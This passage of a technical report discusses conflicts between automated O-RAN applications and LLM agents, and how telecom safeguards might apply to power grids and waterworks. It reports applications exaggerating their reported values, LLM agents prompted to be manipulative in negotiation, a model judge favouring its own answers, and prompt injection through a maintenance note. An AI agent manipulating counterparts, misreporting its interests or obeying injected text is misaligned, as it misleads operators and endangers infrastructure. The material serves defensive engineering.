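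Some methods require each application to report how valuable each possible setting is to it, which gives vendors a reason to exaggerate. One common method, Nash social welfare, chooses the setting with the highest product of the reported values. Suppose power runs from 0 to 1, and for a setting x the energy-saving application reports a value of 1 − x and the throughput application reports x. The method chooses 0.5, where the product x(1 − x) is highest.

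If the throughput application multiplies all its reported values by ten, the chosen setting stays at 0.5. But if it falsely reports a value of zero for settings below 0.6 and x − 0.6 above that, the product becomes (1 − x)(x − 0.6), which is highest at 0.8, much closer to the application's own optimum.

The survey by Wadud and colleagues describes research on an earlier form of network automation, in which one dishonest function reduced overall performance by up to 10 percent in a five-cell simulation. The standard remedy in economics, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, charges each participant for the loss its presence causes the others, which makes honesty the best strategy under certain assumptions. None of the 106 papers in the survey uses this or any other mechanism with that property. Applications usually cannot pay one another, and their effects on KPIs are uncertain.

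The survey describes two alternatives for rApps, both by Armstrong and colleagues. In one, TACIT, rApps vote on one another's proposals, and an rApp's vote counts for less if its earlier predictions were wrong. In a simulation with 19 cells and seven rApps, this weighting reduced the influence of a failing rApp.

ORACLE records each proposal and its predicted effects on a ledger that only approved parties can write to. A program on the ledger applies a published rule to choose between proposals, and the ledger later links the decision to the measured outcome. A prototype with four computers validating the entries processed 932 decisions from 257 simulated conflicts, taking 15.4 seconds on average. That is far too slow for xApps but fast enough for an rApp that submits one plan a night.

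The ledger makes it easier to prove afterwards that a prediction was dishonest, but it does not prevent dishonest predictions. An operator that trusts its own tamper-protected logs may not need it. A shared ledger is more useful when vendors might dispute those logs, for example over who pays for an outage.

A simpler protection is to rely as little as possible on what applications report. The operator can calculate the benefits from its own measurements and set the priorities itself. In AURA, for example, each proposal carries a priority class, and if the energy-saving rApp set its own class, it could label every request as restoring a service guarantee.

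### What the standards leave to the operator

O-RAN's standards define which components take part in resolving a conflict and which messages they exchange, but not which application should prevail. Wadud and colleagues report that ETSI's TS 104 301 lets the near-real-time RIC request help with detecting, avoiding or resolving a conflict, either from the conflicting xApps or from a separate helper xApp, if they offer this service. The specification leaves the platform to choose which help to use. An xApp's advice on its own conflict could be biased in its favour, so a helper from a third party is preferable.

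The O-RAN ALLIANCE's October 2026 release gives the SMO similar responsibilities. One of its services manages conflicts between configuration changes and another manages conflicts between A1 policies. Again, there is no common rule for choosing between conflicting changes or policies. Xia and colleagues note that the standards for the near-real-time RIC also do not specify which limits are absolute, which targets to relax first, or what the platform should do if it runs out of time.

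Two compliant platforms could therefore settle the same conflict in opposite ways. The operator should write its rule for such conflicts into the purchase contract and repeat its joint tests if it changes platforms, even if the applications stay the same.

i14y Lab, the German centre that tested AirHop's rApp, has proposed three metrics for deciding which of several simultaneous conflicts to handle first: severity, reach and vulnerability creation. Its white paper also describes checks before deployment, before each action and afterwards, but the lab has not implemented the whole process.

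### Checking that the fix worked

Of the 71 O-RAN papers in the survey, 41 rely on simulation and 19 on real controllers or testbeds. Most focus on detecting conflicts or deciding which action takes priority, and few check whether the network recovered. For implicit conflicts, no paper demonstrates on a testbed the whole process of noticing an unexpected side effect, finding its cause, correcting it and confirming the recovery.

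Recovery is hard to confirm because traffic changes at the same time. Suppose the guard wakes a cell during the trade fair and average speeds nearby rise from 4 to 12 megabits per second. In a similar area where no cell changed state, speeds rise from 4 to 10 as visitors leave. Waking the cell accounts for only about 2 of the 8 megabits per second gained. Riggio has developed a method for rApps that combines this kind of comparison with tests of which action came before the change. If the evidence doesn't show which of two rApps caused the change, the method reports shared responsibility. It has so far been evaluated only in simulation.

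Conflicts across layers are another gap. The OTIC trial, xTRUCE and both triage studies covered xApps, and AURA covered rApps, but none tested an rApp against an xApp. If the energy-saving rApp puts a cell to sleep through O1 while an xApp moves users into that cell through E2, a guard on either interface detects only one of the two actions. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* leaves the non-real-time RIC to allow or reject an xApp's decision that contradicts its policy, but proposes no rule for deciding.

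dApps make this harder because they act faster than either controller. *dApps* (2022) proposes checking for direct conflicts before a command takes effect and looking for implicit ones afterwards, in the KPIs.

Until someone tests a guard that covers all the layers, the operator can at least keep one shared record of planned and recent changes and have both controllers check it before they act. The order of changes also matters. If a fix wakes one cell and puts another to sleep, the platform should confirm that the first is transmitting before it switches off the second.

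## Applying the lessons to AI agents in other critical infrastructure

The energy-saving and throughput rApps turn measurements into settings. Researchers are now adding agents, built on large language models (LLMs), that take requests in ordinary language and act on them by calling software tools. Vendors are also building AI into power grid and factory equipment. Some telecom controls would suit those systems too, but others depend on mobile network features that a waterworks or a power line may lack.

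### Language-model agents in mobile networks

Machado, Bruno and colleagues (2026), in *ORION*, built an agent that sets up network slices. An operator might type a request for a slice for drone traffic. The LLM fills in a form with details such as speed, delay and duration, and submits it by calling a tool. A server checks the form against a fixed template and rejects it if it is malformed. An rApp then turns the form into an A1 policy, and an xApp calculates how much of the cell the slice needs:

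share of PRBs = requested throughput / maximum capacity of the cell

The xApp reserves 20 percent of the capacity of a 150-megabit-per-second cell to provide 30 megabits per second. The simulated base station rejects any request that exceeds the cell's capacity, and the LLM never sends commands to the base station directly.

The LLM accounted for most of the total delay, and the time it took varied between requests. The xApp and the simulated base station took from a few milliseconds to under a second.

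Unreliable tool use was the main cause of failure. The table shows how often each of six commercial models produced a valid policy.

| Model | Requests | Valid policy | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 100% | 29.7 cents |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100% | 7.6 cents |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78 | 100% | 3.1 cents |
| GPT-5 Nano | 100 | 97% | 0.5 cents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77 | 86% | 0.2 cents |
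| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 17% | 4.8 cents |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 interpreted the requests correctly but usually failed to call the tool. In some cases it asked for details that its instructions described as optional. Both Gemini models called the tool two to six times for a single request, which on a live network might reserve the same capacity several times.

GPT-5 produced a valid policy for every request but identified the right type of slice for only 96 percent of them. The template check would not catch the other 4 percent, because those policies were also valid.

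Machado and colleagues also scored how accurately each model filled in the form. Those scores deserve less weight because the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, gave its own answers the highest average. The prototype did not monitor whether a slice maintained the promised speed after setup.

Newer models have since replaced all six and probably call tools more reliably. But two models from the same company, given the same instructions and tool, scored 100 and 17 percent. An operator should therefore test the model and its tools together and repeat the test when either changes.

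### Agents that negotiate

In an earlier experiment, *MAESTRO* (Chatzistefanidis, Leone and Nikaein) had two LLM agents negotiate over a shared base station. One agent's goal was to cut costs by lowering its throughput, and the other's was to raise throughput. A fair compromise was about 50 megabits per second. The researchers prompted the agents to adopt different personalities and ran 50 negotiations for each pairing.

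Two normal agents settled at about 55 megabits per second in roughly 7 seconds. When the high-throughput agent had instructions to be manipulative, the average rose to 83 against a normal opponent and to 100 against an easily influenced one. Some pairings with a disagreeable or manipulative agent took 20 to 40 seconds and occasionally ended without agreement.

The goals and the base station were the same in every case, so the personalities alone changed the result. This gives operators another problem besides applications that misreport their interests. A vendor could gain capacity for its agent by making it more stubborn, without reporting any false numbers.

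Chatzistefanidis and colleagues then gave the agents an optimizer, a conventional program that calculates a compromise. Without it, the agents ended up an average of 8 megabits per second away from the best compromise. With firm directions from it, they matched that compromise. The optimizer had also supplied the "best compromise" that the researchers measured against, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers still prefer to leave the final decision to the LLM, arguing that it understands the reasons behind a request. That is a good argument for letting an LLM interpret the request, but a weaker one for letting it choose the number.

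Slowness may be a temporary obstacle. *Symbiotic Agents* (2025), a later study that also pairs language models with optimizers, found that smaller language models were about as accurate as larger ones and could complete a control loop in 82 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a near-real-time RIC. It also reports that the pairing made five times fewer decision errors than LLMs alone.

Most designs keep the LLM out of the fast control loop. In *Conflict-Aware Autonomous Resource Orchestration for 5G Edge Slicing Using Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an LLM updates the policy only when the operator's goals change, and a sealed-bid auction with fixed rules divides computing power and bandwidth between slices. In *Agentic Open RAN*, the xApps keep following their last policy if the LLM-driven rApp sends nothing new. Xia and colleagues designed a guard that receives targets from four xApps, which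 can be LLMs or simple scripts.

Operators seem to be taking a similar approach. *AI-RAN cases start to stack (Telco Diary)* (Blackman, 2026) describes automated control loops at Rakuten Mobile and T-Mobile that work within limits that people set.

### What official guidance recommends

Operational technology (OT) is the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes, such as pumping at a waterworks. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance is voluntary and covers machine learning, LLMs and AI agents.

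The firmest recommendation in CISA's guidance is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can produce plausible but false information. It says predictive models typically work close to the equipment, whereas LLMs typically work in business networks, sometimes on data exported from the plant. CISA prefers systems that send OT data to the AI without giving it a permanent route back into the OT network. This suits an AI that gives advice, but an agent that controls equipment needs some way to send commands.

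The AI in the agencies' worked example only gives advice. A fictional company wants it to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and reduce downtime by 25%. A wrong prediction may lead the company to replace a part too early, which is a much smaller risk than letting an agent run the generator.

CISA recommends keeping a person in the loop for AI that controls equipment, but warns that problems can escalate before staff notice them. An engineer can approve a pumping schedule once a day but not a new valve position every second. For AI that changes control logic, the agencies suggest safety thresholds, readings from independent sensors, and points at which a person has to intervene.

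They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. This makes suspending an agent riskier than suspending the energy-saving rApp. A mobile operator can fall back on keeping every cell awake, which takes little skill, but a water company may need people who can run the pumps by hand. Those people need to practise while the agent is still working well.

### Which telecom controls carry over

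The telecom studies tested their methods only on mobile networks, so the last column of this table is an inference based partly on the obstacles CISA describes.

| Telecom control | Condition that makes it work | Does the condition hold in power, water and industry? |
|---|---|---|
| One platform that carries every command | Nothing can bypass the platform | Rarely: equipment has many interfaces, owners and manual controls |
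| Bounded set of actions | The list covers everything the agent can do | Yes for fixed settings, no for agents that can write code |
| Sandbox profiling | The sandbox reproduces the effects that matter | Partly: physical effects are harder to model |
| Conflict checks | The operator knows what each controller affects | Partly: other companies may own some of the controllers |
| Staged release | An early mistake is small and reversible | Often not, especially where one plant serves everyone |
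| Independent laboratories | Many products share the same interfaces | Rarely |

Even telecom networks don't fully meet the first condition. Some xApps bypass the platform's messaging layer, and the Telecom Infra Project describes the current SMO ecosystem as uneven. The problem is greater in OT, where much of the equipment is old and lacks standard data formats, according to CISA. A water company might have pumps from several manufacturers, each with its own protocol, and valves that staff can turn by hand, so a central guard would miss many of the changes to its equipment.

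The operator can instead put limits in the local controller beside each pump, so that they apply no matter who sends the command. This takes more work, because engineers have to program and test each controller separately. It also makes limits that involve several pumps, such as a cap on their total flow, harder to enforce.

As with base stations, a confirmation message is weak evidence that a command succeeded. Plant staff can check the result with a separate sensor, for example by measuring a pump's vibration or the pressure in the pipe.

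#### Tools without a fixed list of actions

ORION's agent is easy to limit because it has one tool for booking a slice, and the server keeps the passwords for the systems behind it. A manifest can describe such an agent completely, but it can't list everything an agent might do if that agent can write and run its own code or reprogram a controller. An attacker could also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a maintenance note.

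The operator should give the agent a few narrow tools, such as one that proposes a pump speed within a fixed range. This reduces the flexibility that makes an LLM attractive, but it gives the reviewer something to test. CISA advises operators to negotiate the right to switch off AI features in equipment that already contains them.

Restricting an agent to a short list of actions is not enough if those actions can do damage in combination. In a waterworks, an agent may be allowed to run a pump and close a valve, but closing the valve quickly while water is flowing can send a pressure wave through the pipe and burst it. A guard there has to consider the state of the equipment and the order and speed of the commands, as well as whether each value is within range.

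#### Testing physical effects

CISA recommends a sequence of tests much like the one for rApps, starting with simple simulations, then realistic setups with real hardware, and finally the working plant. Simulated controllers can speed up testing when the test does not need to model physical effects, but those effects are often the reason for the test. A mobile network emulator can replay three days of traffic, whereas a model of a water system may need to include corroded pipes and chemical reactions that nobody has measured well.

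Rare failures are a further problem. Suppose an agent makes one decision an hour, or 87,600 in ten years, and the company will accept at most one dangerous decision in that time. By the calculation for clean sandbox trials, showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about

3 × 87,600 = 262,800

independent decisions without a failure, or 30 years of operation. A fast simulator could produce that many, but the result would depend on how well it models the plant. Sandbox tests can find faults and help compare agents, but they cannot justify removing a pressure relief valve.

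#### Knowing who controls what

The conflict methods have a better chance of carrying over. Wadud and colleagues find that conflicts have the same structure in three generations of radio network automation, but that the generations differ in how much a coordinator can observe and enforce. Power grids and water systems also have controllers that share equipment or affect the same measurement, so the distinction between direct, indirect and implicit conflicts should apply there too. Observing and enforcing may be harder, because a battery's owner may not want to share its plans with the grid company.

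CISA recommends an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, and warns that closer links between automated actions can make failures cascade. Its guidance does not explain how to test two AI systems that affect the same equipment. PACIFISTA's graph of applications, parameters and KPIs would be a useful addition to the inventory.

LLMs might help draw that graph. *Multi-Agentic AI for Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) describes LLM agents that classify conflict risks among 14 simulated xApps for seven operator goals. A grid engineer could ask such agents to suggest connections, then test each one. The LLM's list should add to the engineer's own rather than replace it, because a missing connection could hide a conflict, while an invented one would waste some of the engineer's time.

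#### Damage that a rollback cannot repair

The live trial of the energy-saving rApp began with three cells whose neighbours covered the same places. A town may have only one water works, and a wrong chlorine dose there could reach every household. Its operators can instead expand the agent's authority in stages, rather than the area it controls. The agent first recommends a dose, then changes it with an engineer's approval, and later adjusts it alone within a narrow range around the engineer's setting.

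Whether an operator can undo an application's changes and whether it can undo the resulting harm are also separate questions here. A water company can restore the old chlorine setting within seconds, but it cannot recall water that people have already drunk. If the harm would be permanent, the agent belongs in the full tier even if its settings are easy to reverse.

#### Who would test the agents

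O-RAN laboratories can run shared tests because many companies build products for the same interfaces. For operational technology (OT), CISA and its partner agencies find that international AI standards mostly suit office and business systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure. They advise operators to test AI products on their own equipment or find out how the vendor tested them, but do not name a laboratory scheme for AI in OT.

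A large power company may be able to follow this advice, but a small water company probably cannot. Several water companies with the same pump controller could jointly pay a laboratory to test an agent on it. They could share results on how the agent responds to a broken sensor, but each would still have to check how that response affects its own pipes.

### Two agents on one power line

These controls might work together, for example, on an 11-kilovolt power line with a battery at its far end. The grid company's agent controls the voltage by adjusting the transformer at the start of the line. Another company's agent charges the battery when electricity is cheap and discharges it when the price rises.

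The battery's approximate effect on the voltage at the far end, as a share of the normal voltage, is

change = R × P / V²

where R is the resistance of the line, P is the battery's power and V is the normal voltage. (The full formula has a second term for reactive power, which is zero here.) With a resistance of 2 ohms and a power of 2 megawatts, the change is

2 × 2,000,000 / 11,000² ≈ 0.033

Charging therefore lowers the voltage by 3.3 percentage points, and discharging raises it by the same amount.

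Suppose that without the battery the voltage at the far end is 99 percent of normal, and that it must stay between 95 and 105 percent. The voltage agent aims for 99 to 101 percent. It can move the transformer by one step of 1.25 percentage points each minute.

| Situation | Transformer setting | Voltage at the far end |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage agent alone, battery idle | Normal | 99.0% |
| Battery agent alone, charging | Normal | 95.7% |
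| Battery agent alone, discharging | Normal | 102.3% |
| Both agents, after a period of charging | Three steps up | 99.4% |
| Both agents, just after the switch to discharging | Still three steps up | 106.1% |
| Both agents, just after the switch back to charging | Two steps down | 93.2% |

Each agent stays within the limits when it runs alone, but together they exceed the upper limit and then fall below the lower one. A guard that only checks for two commands to the same device would not detect this indirect conflict, and neither would a reviewer who tested the agents separately.

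The voltage returns to the permitted range within a minute or two, but by then it may have damaged customers' appliances. The transformer also wears out faster. It moves five steps after each switch, or ten for every cycle of charging and discharging. At three cycles a day, that is almost 11,000 movements a year, compared with none if the battery is idle.

The closest telecom evidence comes from Natanzi and Tang, whose two rApps made a shared pool of radio capacity swing back and forth. They used simple rule-based agents to show that the interaction alone was enough to cause the instability. This makes it more plausible that agents on a power line could have the same problem, though the study didn't test that.

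Two changes would help. The first is to make the battery switch gradually. A full switch changes the voltage by 6.6 points, and the transformer can correct 1.25 points a minute, so the battery should take at least

6.6 / 1.25 ≈ 5.3 minutes

This keeps the voltage within the limits but does not reduce the wear. The second is to let the voltage agent accept anything from 95.5 to 104.5 percent. The battery alone keeps the voltage between 95.7 and 102.3 percent, so the transformer would no longer have to move. This resembles the overlapping target ranges that Zolghadr and colleagues studied. The transformer would still have to move on days with higher demand, so the operator should keep the gradual switch as well.

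Both companies have to accept these limits, because no single platform carries commands to both the transformer and the battery. The grid company can make the gradual switch a condition of connecting the battery, and require the battery's controller to enforce it. It also needs a protective relay that disconnects the battery if the voltage goes too high, with settings that neither agent can change.

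An LLM could help with the slower decisions. The battery's owner might ask it to earn as much as possible without wearing out the transformer, and it could propose a schedule for engineers at both companies to approve. It should not negotiate the voltage from moment to moment, because the agents in MAESTRO needed at least several seconds to agree, and a battery can switch from charging to discharging in under a second.

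The trial could sensibly start at low power, but the results could give false reassurance. With the battery at 1 megawatt, the voltage agent raises the transformer by only two steps during charging, and the voltage peaks at 103.2 percent after the switch. The conflict pushes the voltage above the upper limit only at higher power, so the companies should simulate full power before they approve each increase.

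The fallback depends on the time of day. At 106 percent, disconnecting the battery solves the problem. But on a winter evening, heavy demand might lower the voltage at the far end to 93 percent, and a discharging battery would raise it to 96.3. If the battery were disconnected then, the voltage would fall below the limit until the transformer had moved up two steps. The grid company therefore needs a separate fallback for each condition, and its staff should rehearse both before either agent takes control.
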